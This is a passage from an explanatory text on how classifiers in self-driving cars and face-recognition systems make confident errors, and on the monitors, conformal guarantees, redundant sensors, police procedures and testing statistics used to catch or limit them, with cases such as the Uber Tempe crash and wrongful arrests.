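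The layer before the logits represents the image as a list of numbers called a feature vector. A distance score measures how far this vector lies from those of training images. A mattress on a motorway may produce a vector far from those of every known class. To compute the score, the system has to store and search many training vectors or fit a simpler description of where they lie.

These detectors are less useful for errors on familiar objects. If a pedestrian's feature vector lies among those of cyclists, the distance to the nearest cyclist is small and the wrong answer looks normal to the detector. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that distance methods designed for unfamiliar inputs consistently do worse than softmax at finding misclassifications. Much of what these methods measure is how clearly an image belongs to one class, which the softmax score already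 reflects.

Shin and Kim looked for information that softmax leaves out. In one network with 768 features, a small change in the feature vector can leave the score almost unchanged in 767 of 768 independent directions. Their method, CANARY, uses some of these directions and needs no retraining:

1. It collects the feature vectors of training images that the network classified correctly.
2. It removes the 512 directions in which these vectors vary most, because they mainly separate the classes.
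3. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from a new image to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class.
4. It converts this distance and the softmax score into percentiles among correctly classified validation images, then combines them with a weight chosen on validation data.

In tests of five networks on altered and unusual images, the combined score ranked errors at least as well as softmax did in 382 of 385 comparisons. But for two versions of one network, the probability that a correct answer outranked a wrong one rose by only 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points. Gains were largest where softmax had ranked errors poorly. CANARY was a safe addition to a softmax threshold in these tests, but it left most of the ranking problem unsolved.

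The reconstruction check that Mao and colleagues used on their model car uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. They measured how often this check and several other signals gave a higher anomaly score to an image from a disturbed drive than to one from an ordinary drive, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Signal | Average over darkness, blur, steering fault and delay |
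|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 49% |
| Largest softmax value | 54% |
| Size of the feature vector | 66% |
| Reconstruction error | 83% |

The softmax score barely changed under the disturbances, although the network became much worse at predicting whether the car would stay on the track. Reconstruction error was far more informative, but computing it requires running a second network. This error compares pixels, so it can miss a familiar-looking object in the wrong place.

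### Training on outliers

Developers can also teach a classifier to give low scores to images that belong to none of its classes. They collect such images, called outliers, and add a second term to the training penalty:

$$L = -\log p_y(x) \;-\; \lambda \,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(\tilde{x})$$

The first term falls as the score for the correct class y of an ordinary image x rises. The second is smallest when the outlier x̃ gets the same score, 1/K, for every class, and λ sets the weight of this second term. With three classes and λ = 1, an outlier that produces the logits 6, 2 and 1 adds 3.02 to the penalty, while equal scores would add 1.10.

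Training on outliers adds no computation when the system is in use, but developers have to gather the outliers and retrain the network. It works best on unfamiliar objects that resemble the outliers. The classifier that Hein and colleagues trained on noise, for example, learned to give low scores to house numbers but not to photographs from other classes. It also does little when the network mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, because both belong to known classes.

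Mao and colleagues used altered training images only to fit the correction that lowers confidence when reconstruction is poor. The alterations included fog, pixelation and image compression. The correction also helped on dark and blurred images, although it had not been fitted to either kind. In darkness, the average calibration error was still 16.5%.

### Networks that predict failure

A separate network can learn to predict whether the classifier's answer is right. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) proposed training this network to estimate the softmax value of the correct class. If an image of a pedestrian produces logits of 6 for "car", 2 for "pedestrian" and 1 for a third class, the classifier answers "car" with a score of 0.976, but the softmax value of the correct class is only 0.018.

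This target separates right and wrong answers better than the largest softmax value does. If the correct class has a value above 1/2, no other class can have a higher one, so the answer is right. If its value is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher one, so the answer is wrong. Between these two values, the answer can be right or wrong.

When the system is in use, nobody knows the correct class, so the second network has to estimate the value from the classifier's features. Corbière and colleagues attached five small layers to the classifier and trained them to minimise the squared difference between the estimate and the true value, leaving the classifier unchanged. They then adjusted a copy of the classifier's feature layers for this task, which improves the estimate but requires the system to run both copies.

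The method outperformed softmax, Monte Carlo dropout and a distance-based score on images of digits, small photographs and road scenes. It can catch confident errors that follow a pattern in the training data, such as those involving pedestrians partly hidden by parked cars. It has less to learn from when the classifier makes almost no mistakes on its training images. It can also fail on the same images as the classifier, because it starts from the same features.

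### Conformal prediction

The signals above rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong, but they do not guarantee an error rate. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to almost any signal. It uses a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a label fits an image. A simple score is one minus the label's softmax value.

With 999 calibration images and an error target of 1%, the common version called split conformal prediction works as follows:

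1. Engineers set aside 999 labelled images that played no part in training and compute the nonconformity score of each correct label.
2. They sort the 999 scores from smallest to largest.
3. They calculate the rank of the cut-off, rounding up if necessary: (999 + 1) × (1 − 0.01) = 990. The cut-off is the 990th smallest score.
4. For a new image, the system keeps every label whose nonconformity score is at or below the cut-off.

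Suppose the cut-off is 0.97, so the system keeps labels with a softmax value of at least 0.03. An image with the values 0.90 for "car", 0.08 for "pedestrian" and 0.02 for "cyclist" gets the set {car, pedestrian}. A system that answers only when one label remains would abstain. If the values are 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007, it answers "car".

The set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 99% if the 999 calibration images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, and the set omits the correct label only if that rank is among the ten highest. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor network produces larger sets and abstains more often.

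Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption if engineers draw all the cases at random from one pool. It fails if they calibrate on clear days and the car then drives into fog. Consecutive images from one drive are not exchangeable with a random collection either, because fog persists from one image to the next.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only an average over all images, so errors can still cluster in one group or scene, as they can with a calibrated classifier. For example, an identity check could meet a 1% error target with a 20% error rate for a group that makes up 5% of users, if it made no errors on anyone else.

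The guarantee also does not apply separately to the cases the system answers. Over 10,000 images, a 1% target allows 100 errors. If the system answers 8,000 and abstains on the rest, all 100 errors could be among the answers, which gives a selective risk of 1.25%. The 1% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so with one particular set of 999 images, the true error rate would usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

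Engineers can calibrate the cut-off separately for each group or kind of scene. At a 1% target, this takes at least 99 labelled cases per group, and many more for a stable cut-off. The system must also recognise which group or kind of scene each input belongs to.

### Detection thresholds for each kind of weather

Taylor and colleagues used a related method, conformal risk control, to set their detector's thresholds. It limits the average share of objects that the detector misses in an image. For n calibration images from one kind of weather and a limit α, they chose the highest threshold τ that satisfied

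$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here R̂(τ) is the average share of objects missed in the calibration images. The second term allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the new image. With 128 calibration images and a limit of 20%, R̂(τ) must not exceed 19.4%.

On real photographs of fog, rain, snow and sand, separate thresholds kept the miss rate on new images between 18.8% and 19.4%. They produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image, compared with 43 to 117 at night. The method counts objects that the detector missed, which many conformal methods for detectors do not. Taylor and colleagues point out that a guarantee about the boxes a detector reports does not cover missed objects.

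No threshold could have met a much stricter limit on missed objects, because between 11% and 18% of the objects never appeared among the detector's candidate boxes, even at a minimum score of 0.001. To miss at most 5% of objects, a designer would need a better detector or another sensor.

Taylor and colleagues then tried to replace the weather thresholds with a probability for each box. A model made of many small decision trees estimates this probability from 68 measurements, such as the box's size, its overlap with other boxes and the scores of competing classes. On ordinary driving images, the model's calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points.

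In fog, however, the model underestimated the probability that a box contained a real object. Under the rule given earlier, accepting ten false alarms to avoid one miss means a cut-off of 1/11, or 9.1%. In the foggy images, 17% of the boxes near that cut-off contained real objects, so the system discarded some boxes the designer would have wanted to keep. The model was overconfident that the discarded boxes were empty, although fog had not made the detector overconfident about the objects it reported.

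### Monitors that predict unsafe driving

A monitor can also evaluate the whole driving system rather than individual labels. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues built an early example, SelfOracle, described in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020). They trained an autoencoder on ordinary simulated driving and used its reconstruction error as a warning that the car was entering unfamiliar conditions. They fitted a statistical distribution to the errors from ordinary driving and set the alarm threshold at the value that 5% or 1% of those errors should exceed. The system averaged recent errors so that one odd image would not trigger an alarm.

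They tested SelfOracle in 72 simulations with three driving networks on three tracks. Each network drove in ordinary conditions and in seven others that combined darkness, rain, snow and fog. The researchers then checked whether the monitor had raised an alarm in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before a crash or a departure from the road. These are the results for the autoencoder that predicted most of these events:

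| Intended false alarm rate | Crashes and departures predicted | False alarms, altered conditions | False alarms, ordinary conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

The false alarm rates are percentages of the windows that did not precede a crash or departure. In altered conditions at the 5% setting, only 28% of the alarms preceded a crash or departure.

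SelfOracle could give up to six seconds' warning, but Stocco and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect the test design. The simulated weather worsened gradually, so the images looked unusual well before the car left the road, whereas a child can run out from behind a parked car without warning. The monitor also detects unusual images rather than danger. A similar monitor might have raised no alarm before the Tempe crash, which happened on a dry road that Uber's test cars had often driven.

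Later monitors try to predict the danger itself. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, trained networks to estimate from recent camera images the probability that a system would still be safe some time later. The systems were a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a physical model car. Some networks predicted safety directly from the images. Others first forecast what the camera would record and then estimated safety from that forecast, which tended to work better over longer periods.

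The conformal rank rule was used to put a margin around the calibrated probabilities. For the racing car, the average margin was about 0.09, so a predicted safety of 0.85 would have a range from 0.76 to 0.94. With a target of 95%, the margins contained the true calibration error 96% to 99% of the time. The guarantee applies to the average over a group of similar predictions, so the chance of safety in one particular situation may fall outside the range.

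The monitor was well calibrated on average but unreliable in dangerous situations. The design that predicted the racing car's safety most accurately still labelled 18% of unsafe cases "safe" when forecasting 60 images ahead, and 36% when forecasting 180 ahead.

### When the monitor is also wrong

One objection to monitors is that they are classifiers too, so they can also be confidently wrong. The 2025 study by Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin strongly supports this objection. Their image-based safety monitor wrongly labelled 0.42% of unsafe cases "safe" on ordinary images of the racing car, but 52.78% on distorted images from the system's own forecasts, which is slightly worse than a coin toss.

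The researchers reduced the rate to 7.07% by adjusting the judge slightly for each new image, so that its answers for several altered copies of the image became more consistent and more certain. This needed no labels, but it helped less with the pole, where the rate fell from 21.5% to 16.7%, and the model car, where it fell from 18.3% to 9.2%. However, if the judge starts with the wrong answer on every copy, the adjustment makes it more certain of that answer.

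A monitor can still be useful if it fails on different cases from the classifier, but its overall detection rate does not show whether it does. In the example at the start, suppose a monitor detects 160 of the classifier's 200 errors, or 80%. If 150 of those are low-scoring errors that the threshold already removes, the monitor catches only 10 of the 50 confident errors. Developers should therefore measure the monitor's detection rate on the confident errors alone.

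They also need to count the correct answers that the monitor rejects. If it flags 3% of the 8,950 correct answers above the threshold, the system withholds about 270 of them to remove those 10 errors. A monitor that caught 40 of the 50 errors while rejecting the same number of correct answers would be far more valuable, although both monitors could be described as detecting most errors.

The objection is right that monitors cannot eliminate confident errors, but they can still help. CANARY and reconstruction error both detect some problems that the softmax score misses, so the third premise of the safety argument, that safeguards respond only to low scores, is not true of every system. It is still true of errors that also look normal to the monitor.

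### The harm of abstaining too often

Every one of these methods can remove more errors if engineers let it abstain more often. The early work by Chow, to which researchers trace the reject option, treats this as a question of costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, abstention costs c, and an answer has probability p of being right. Answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should answer only if

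$$p \ge 1 - c$$

If a wrong answer is 1,000 times as bad as abstaining, the classifier should answer only when its estimated probability of being correct is at least 0.999. This rule requires calibrated probabilities, and it cannot reject a wrong answer to which the classifier assigns a probability above the threshold.

The consequences of abstaining depend on where the car is. Slowing down on an empty street may delay it by a few seconds, while stopping in a fast motorway lane can cause a collision. If an error were 10 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop on the motorway, and 10,000 times as harmful on the street, the confidence threshold for accepting a classification would be 0.9 on the motorway and 0.9999 on the street. A single threshold would be too strict on the motorway or too loose on the street.

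SelfOracle's results suggest how often a car might stop. A false alarm rate of 4.6% in ordinary conditions means about 55 false alarms an hour, since an hour contains 1,200 three-second windows. A stricter setting, with a rate of 0.2%, would still produce two or three. That setting would be tolerable only if the car responded mildly to each alarm, and it would miss 44% of the crashes and departures in the simulations. A driver who gets dozens of needless warnings may also start to ignore them.

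Refusals in identity checks affect people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a bank checks 100,000 customers a day, and a stricter setting stops 20 more impostors but refuses another 2,000 genuine customers, or 100 for every impostor. The stricter setting may be worthwhile if trained staff can resolve each case in a few minutes, but not if the refused customers lose access to their money for a week.

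Most of the refusals may also go to one group of customers. With an average refusal rate of 2%, the rate could be 1% for most customers and 21% for the 5% who have old phones or poor lighting at home. The bank would need to measure refusals separately for these customers and offer them another way to prove who they are.

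## Independent checks on a confident answer

Calibration and better confidence signals make a network's output more reliable, but some confident errors remain. Engineers can also plan for these errors by designing the rest of the system so that no single output is enough to cause harm, however high its score. In a car, radar might trigger the brakes for an object that the camera network has labelled "road". Police might need evidence independent of the photographs before arresting anyone.

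### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose a car has two detection channels, such as a camera network and a radar, and each misses an object once in 1,000 cases. If either channel can trigger the brakes, the car fails to react only when both miss. If their misses are independent, this happens once in a million cases (0.001 × 0.001).

A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats both channels at once. A simple model assumes that a fraction β of each channel's misses come from shared causes and that the rest are independent. If each channel misses with probability p, then

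$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta p + \bigl[(1-\beta)\,p\bigr]^2$$

If each channel misses one time in 1,000 (p) and 5% of those misses have shared causes (β), both channels miss together about 51 times in a million. Shared causes account for 50 of those and coincidence for one. A third channel with the same weakness would lower the total only to 50, while halving β would lower it to 26. Making the channels more different therefore helps more than adding another, even when they share only a few causes of failure.

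Weather can make channels fail together even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose each channel misses 0.01% of objects in clear weather and 9% in fog, and fog accounts for 1% of cases. Each channel then misses about 0.1% of objects on average. But both miss the same object about 81 times in a million, almost always in fog, even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather.

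Two networks can also fail together because they share training data and labels. If the people who labelled the images overlooked pedestrians behind parked cars, both networks may learn to overlook them too. Sensors that work in completely different ways can still share software, and one faulty tracker can discard what all of them detected.

Engineers can estimate the overlap by collecting one channel's misses and checking the other channel's output in the same cases. Of 1,000 objects the camera misses, an independent radar would also miss about one. With β at 5%, it would miss about 51.

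The rule for combining the channels matters too. The table assumes that the channels are independent and that each also raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 checks of an empty road.

| Rule for braking | Misses per million objects | False alarms per million checks |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two channels, either can brake | 1 | 1,999 |
| Two channels, both must agree | 1,999 | 1 |
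| Three channels, two must agree | 3 | 3 |

A second channel that can only confirm the first one's detections therefore makes missed objects more common.

### Braking without a label

A car can avoid hitting an object without classifying it. A lidar measures how far each laser pulse travels before something reflects it. The space up to that point is probably empty, the point itself is occupied, and the space behind it is unknown. Software can divide the surroundings into small cells, mark each one as free, occupied or unknown, and allow the car to drive only through free cells. A mattress then blocks the path even if the classifier labels it "vehicle" or "road", or gives it no label.

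This check corrects the assumption that space without a detected object is safe to drive through. It also causes unnecessary braking, because exhaust fumes, spray and plastic bags can reflect laser light. Some systems instead use a trained network to estimate occupied space from camera images, but that network can confidently mark an occupied cell as free.

A check on current positions alone would have come too late in Tempe. Uber's system first placed the woman partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, but its braking limits meant it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time. The check also has to use the object's movement. If an object is four metres to the side of the car's path and moves towards the path at 1.4 metres per second, a normal walking speed, it will reach the path in just under three seconds. The software can calculate this without classifying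 the object if it keeps the object's earlier positions.

### What Uber changed after Tempe

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. The table lists the changes the NTSB described, with an assessment of how much each would help if the system confidently labelled a pedestrian "vehicle" throughout her approach.

| Feature | At the crash | After the changes | Effect if the label stays wrong |
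|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off in automated mode | On | Can stop the car unless it makes the same error |
| Response to an emergency | Braking suppressed for one second | Immediate braking | Helps once the system predicts a collision |
| Limit on braking build-up | 5 m/s² per second | 20 m/s² per second | Helps once the system predicts a collision |
| Object's earlier positions | Discarded when the label changed | Kept | Little, because the label does not change |
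| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No goal of crossing | Can have that goal | None, because it requires the label "pedestrian" |
| Operators in the car | One | Two | Either may see her |

Keeping an object's history mainly solves the problem of changing labels. A wrong label that stays the same can still override useful evidence about motion. When the system labeled the woman a "vehicle" for long enough to use her movement, it predicted that she would continue along the next lane.

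Volvo's braking system was the most independent of the automatic checks because another company had developed it and it used its own sensors. In the Volvo simulations described earlier, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before, which usually gave the woman time to walk clear. In the three variations where the car still hit her, the impact speed was below 10 mph. But the simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they could not show how often both systems might miss the same person. Volvo's system also had to recognise her as a pedestrian or cyclist, which made it a second classifier rather than a check that works without labels.

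Uber deliberately switched off Volvo's system because both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's own. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which commands take priority in each situation. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of redundancy, and that restoring that layer reduced the risk of testing.

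### Minimal risk manoeuvres

When a car cannot safely continue its trip, it can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop in its lane or on the hard shoulder. A low confidence score can trigger this manoeuvre. If the system makes a confident error, the score stays high, but disagreement between channels can still trigger the manoeuvre, for example when the camera network classifies the road as clear and the radar detects an object 60 metres ahead.

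When radar contradicts a confident classification, the car can brake gently at first. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) that brakes at 2 m/s² for one second slows to 18 metres per second. If it then brakes hard, at an assumed 7 m/s², it stops in 23.1 metres instead of the 28.6 it would have needed at its original speed. The car can brake harder if the disagreement persists, and if the radar was wrong, the passengers lose a few seconds.

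A safety manoeuvre, such as pulling over, can cause harm if it depends on another unchecked classification. A Cruise car wrongly classified a collision as a side impact, then pulled over, dragging a pedestrian. A check that detected any object around or beneath the car, without having to classify it, might have kept the car still. Stopping in the wrong place, such as on a railway crossing, also creates a new hazard.

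### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Carmakers disagree about whether a car needs sensors other than cameras. Supporters of camera-only systems argue that people drive by sight and that road signs, lane markings and traffic lights are designed to be seen. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to every car, which helps a company collect more training images. Readings from additional sensors can conflict with the camera images, and the software then has to choose which to use. A radar may detect a metal bridge as an obstacle, and a car that acts on that reading will brake unnecessarily.

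Those who favour several kinds of sensor reply that cameras fail for the same reasons, so a second camera facing the same low sun is a poor check on the first. Radar uses its own radio waves, which work in glare and darkness and pass through fog much better than light. However, radar gives a coarse picture and can have difficulty distinguishing a stopped car from a roadside object. Lidar supplies its own light and measures shape precisely, but thick fog scatters its pulses.

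The strongest public evidence against relying on cameras alone comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla FSD crashes in poor visibility. Tesla said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", a way of processing camera data that eliminates the effect of glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released this update or which cars had it. Better processing may recover detail from a very bright image but not light that dust has blocked.

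The crashes do not show that radar would have prevented them. NHTSA does not report how far these cars drove in poor visibility or the crash rate of similar cars with radar. A fairer test would be to fit both sensors to the same cars and run the software on their recordings with and without the radar data.

The Uber crash in Tempe shows that different kinds of sensors do not provide independent checks if they all feed one tracker. The car's radar detected the woman first and estimated her speed. When lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the system treated her as a new object with no known speed. The software gave some sensors priority over others and combined their data into one label and one track, so the planner received no separate radar warning.

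There is a strong physical case for using a second kind of sensor to detect obstacles hidden by glare or darkness. The case is much weaker for a closed road or a police officer's hand signal, which a car's sensors can capture clearly and its software can still misclassify. Supporters of camera-only systems are right that disagreements between sensors are a problem, but a car can respond to them by slowing down instead of immediately choosing one sensor.

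### Checks on a face match

Before it searches, an identity system can use an image-quality gate to reject a photograph in which the face is too small, blurred, dark, covered or turned away, regardless of how high a match might score. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes a case near St Louis in which police searched with a blurry image of an attacker whose face was partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask. The software's manual required a high-quality image, but the system still returned candidates, and police arrested one of them, Christopher Gatlin. A gate could have stopped that search, but it would not have prevented the false match to Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky, because the bank's footage was clear.

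Phones and banks can require a second factor, such as a PIN. If a stranger passes the face check once in 10,000 attempts and has three guesses at a four-digit PIN, the chance of passing both is about three in 100 million. Both checks are weaker against the owner's brother, because being closely related makes him more likely to share the owner's features and to know the PIN. If he passes the face check 10% of the time and has a 50% chance of knowing the PIN, his chance of passing both is 5%.

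In a blind review, two examiners compare the faces separately, without seeing the software's score or each other's answer. They can still make the same mistakes because they look at the same faces. Suppose each examiner wrongly accepts 20% of lookalikes. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. But if one lookalike in ten is so close that every examiner accepts it, and the remaining errors are independent, both would accept about 11%.

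Even trained examiners can be sure of a wrong match. The Washington Post quotes a Michigan state examiner who chose Robert Williams from hundreds of candidates in a search for a watch thief. She testified that she "loved" how his facial hair grew and the thickness of his lips. Detroit police arrested him partly because of her choice.

Independent evidence has to connect the suspect to the crime through something other than appearance. Eurasia Review proposes removing the software's suggestion from the case file and asking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the offence. Suppose a match has a 32% chance of being right, as in the earlier example with few enrolled offenders. If a witness picks the suspect from a line-up of less similar faces, that might multiply the odds by 1.5, which raises the chance to 41%. If instead a phone record places the suspect at the scene, and such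 a record would exist for 80% of guilty suspects but only one in 1,000 innocent ones, the chance rises from 32% to 99.7%.

Outside evidence can also expose mistakes that no comparison of faces would find. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes Nick, a Jacksonville man whose photographs a stranger had copied from the internet and sent to an undercover officer posing as a child. Face recognition correctly led police to the man in the photographs, but he had not sent the messages. A judge signed the warrant and prosecutors pursued the charges, but neither caught the error because both relied on the same thin police investigation. Tracing the account that sent the messages would have been a much more independent check.

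### Detroit's settlement

Detroit has turned the rule that a match is only a lead into detailed procedures that a court can enforce. Williams sued the city over his arrest, and the two sides settled in June 2024. Detroit did not admit liability, but it agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. The terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024):

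| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Request | Still images only, for serious violent crimes or first-degree home invasion |
| Image quality | An examiner must reject an unsuitable probe |
| Review of the match | Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off |
| Line-up | A supervisor must confirm independent, reliable evidence against the suspect before the line-up takes place |
| Conduct of the line-up | An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time |
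| Arrest or warrant request | Reliable evidence beyond the match and any line-up, with written approval from two commanders |
| Disclosure | The warrant request must include a report on the search, with the original image and any editing |

The most important rule is that a match followed by a line-up is not enough for an arrest. The city instructs officers to avoid fillers who look too much like the suspect, so an innocent lookalike may resemble the offender more than anyone else in the line-up. Requiring other evidence before a line-up reduces the chance that such a person will be in it.

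The search report must also give the number and dates of the candidate's other photographs in the database. This could help an examiner notice that only one of several photographs resembles the probe, the pattern Bhatta and colleagues used to detect false matches. The review of the match is weaker because the rules allow the second examiner to know the first one's choice. They also let the examiner decide when an image is unsuitable.

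Detroit agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed face searches from 2017 to August 2023 and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that police and prosecutors must also tell defence lawyers when they have used face recognition as evidence. The court can enforce the agreement for four years, and the city cannot propose weaker protections during that time.

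Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of the nine produced a lead. The settlement may not explain the whole decline, since Detroit was already revising its forms in 2023 and faced another lawsuit over an arrest that year. There are also too few recent searches to judge how well the new checks catch false matches, and the totals do not show how many crimes police might have solved with more searches.

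### Why written policies failed elsewhere

Many police departments already had a rule against relying on a face recognition match alone. The Washington Post identified 75 departments that used face recognition and obtained enough detail from 23 of them to see whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people without other evidence, in most cases against their own policies. These departments were not a random sample, so the result cannot be used to estimate a national rate.

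Police in Florence, Kentucky, where a detective's complaint led to the warrant for Osorio's arrest, had a policy that forbade officers to treat a match as probable cause without further investigation, Diario Judicial reports. Yet the Washington Post found four Florence cases in which police arrested people without independent corroboration. The local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use common sense when identifying suspects. Some departments told the newspaper that officers could judge for themselves whether two photographs showed the same person. An officer who counts that judgement as corroboration can believe he is following the rule when he has checked only the resemblance that produced the match.

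Judges could not enforce the policies if they did not know about the search. The complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified", and the Florence detective wrote that he had used investigative tools. Detroit's requirement to attach the search report addresses this problem.

A policy can also fail when a match comes from another force. Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors but refuse to close* explains that Fargo police were supposed to send photographs to a state intelligence centre. Instead, detectives received Angela Lipps's name from neighbouring West Fargo, which had searched with a photograph from a fake identity card. Fargo's police chief said he would not have allowed this use of face recognition had he known. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the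 city has since acknowledged it had no formal written policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training. The city maintains that investigators also used other methods and did not violate Lipps's rights.

Additional sign-offs do not solve the problem if everyone reviews the same evidence. Detroit police told Michigan Public that after Williams's arrest they had introduced a policy with three independent sign-offs. Officers still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match in 2023. Miami's assistant police chief told Congress that his force treated matches "like an anonymous tip", according to the digital rights group EFF. Miami police nevertheless jailed Jason Vernau for three days in July 2024 over a forged cheque. The software had correctly matched him to a bank video, but the bank had sent police footage of the wrong customer. Checking the time of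 his transaction would have revealed the mistake.

### Seconds on the road, months in an investigation

A car at 45 mph covers about 20 metres every second, so it cannot wait for certainty, and continuing at the same speed is itself a decision. Checks on its classifications must therefore run automatically, and each must lead to an action that is reasonably safe even if the warning is false. For example, the car can slow down while it gathers more evidence.

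An investigator can usually check an alibi, a payment record or a phone's location before relying on a match. Police had the image of the attack attributed to Gatlin for months before they arrested him, so a few more days of checking would have made little difference. Waiting is risky if a violent offender may attack again, but officers can watch a suspect or question him before they have grounds to arrest him.

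Live face recognition leaves less time for checks, because the person may walk away within a minute. According to Eurasia Review, Western Australia's operational policy does not let officers arrest someone on an alert alone. They must first confirm the person's identity, which a document or fingerprint can do quickly when the person is wanted on an existing warrant. Checking a match to an unknown suspect in old footage is harder, because confirming the matched person's name does not show that he committed the crime.

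## Testing and regulating for confident errors

A developer who claims that a system rarely makes confident errors needs a test that counts them. Accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) do not count them, and two systems can have the same accuracy and ECE even if one makes many confident errors and the other makes very few.

### Measures that count confident errors

Suppose two classifiers each label 10,000 images, and the system acts on any answer with a score above 0.98.

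| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers above the threshold | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Mean score of these answers | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| Errors among them | 120 | 8 |
| Answers below the threshold | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Mean score of these answers | 0.900 | 0.864 |
| Errors among them | 180 | 292 |
| Overall accuracy | 97% | 97% |
| ECE | 1% | 1% |

Classifier A makes 15 times as many confident errors as B. The ECE does not show this because it measures the size of each gap between confidence and accuracy, but not its direction. Above the threshold, A is right less often than its scores imply, and B is right more often than its scores imply.

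The error rate above the operating threshold does show the difference between A and B. These confident errors make up 1.2% of all images for A and 0.08% for B. Selective risk, the share of answers above the threshold that are wrong, is 1.5% for A and 0.1% for B. Developers should publish either figure with the coverage, the share of images answered above the threshold (80% here), because answering less often can lower both.

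For face searches, the equivalent is the false negative identification rate (FNIR) at a fixed false positive identification rate (FPIR), such as 0.1%. A vendor that published only the FNIR could lower it by loosening the threshold. NIST's tests report the two rates together.

These are still averages. *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (Razeghi, 2026) notes that a match rate averaged over a population does not limit the rate for any particular pair of people. A system with an average false match rate (FMR) of one in a million could still confuse two particular sisters half the time. The threshold needed to meet a target rate also differs between face recognisers, so a police force that changes its software has to set the threshold again.

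### Weighting errors by their effect on the car

Safety engineers usually define risk as how often a harm occurs multiplied by how severe it is. Abrecht and colleagues point out that standard training penalties and test measures don't account for severity. A bus labelled "truck" counts as much as a person labelled "road", although only the second error is likely to make a car hit someone.

One way to include severity is to run the planner twice on each recorded scene, once with the network's output and once with the correct labels. If C is the cost of carrying out a plan in the real scene, the average harm from perception errors over n scenes is

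$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\,C(\text{plan from network's output}) - C(\text{plan from correct labels})\,\bigr]$$

Each error could be weighted by the speed of any impact, or by how hard the car has to brake. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second fails to detect a pedestrian in its path for one second. If she is 200 metres away when the error begins, the braking needed to stop in time rises from 1.0 to 1.1 m/s², which hardly matters. If she is 40 metres away, it rises from 5 to 10 m/s², about the limit for tyres on a dry road. Both errors count the same if they are not weighted.

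Weighting can also improve a system's score. If most of its errors concern distant objects, an unweighted measure makes it look less safe than it is. The main drawback is that the weighted score depends on the planner as well as the network, so engineers have to repeat the calculation whenever either changes.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

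$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To support a claim that the error rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without an error. If the system makes one error, they need 4.7 million trials, and if it makes two, 6.3 million.

A good system can still fail such a test. If its true error rate is one in ten million, a tenth of the claimed rate, it has a 26% chance of making at least one error in three million trials.

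The labels also have to be extremely accurate. If annotators mislabel one image in 1,000, three million images will include about 3,000 wrong labels. Someone would have to re-examine every apparent error to find the few real ones. A wrong label that matches the network's wrong answer would hide an error.

Estimating the rate of road deaths requires even larger samples. The US averages about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower.

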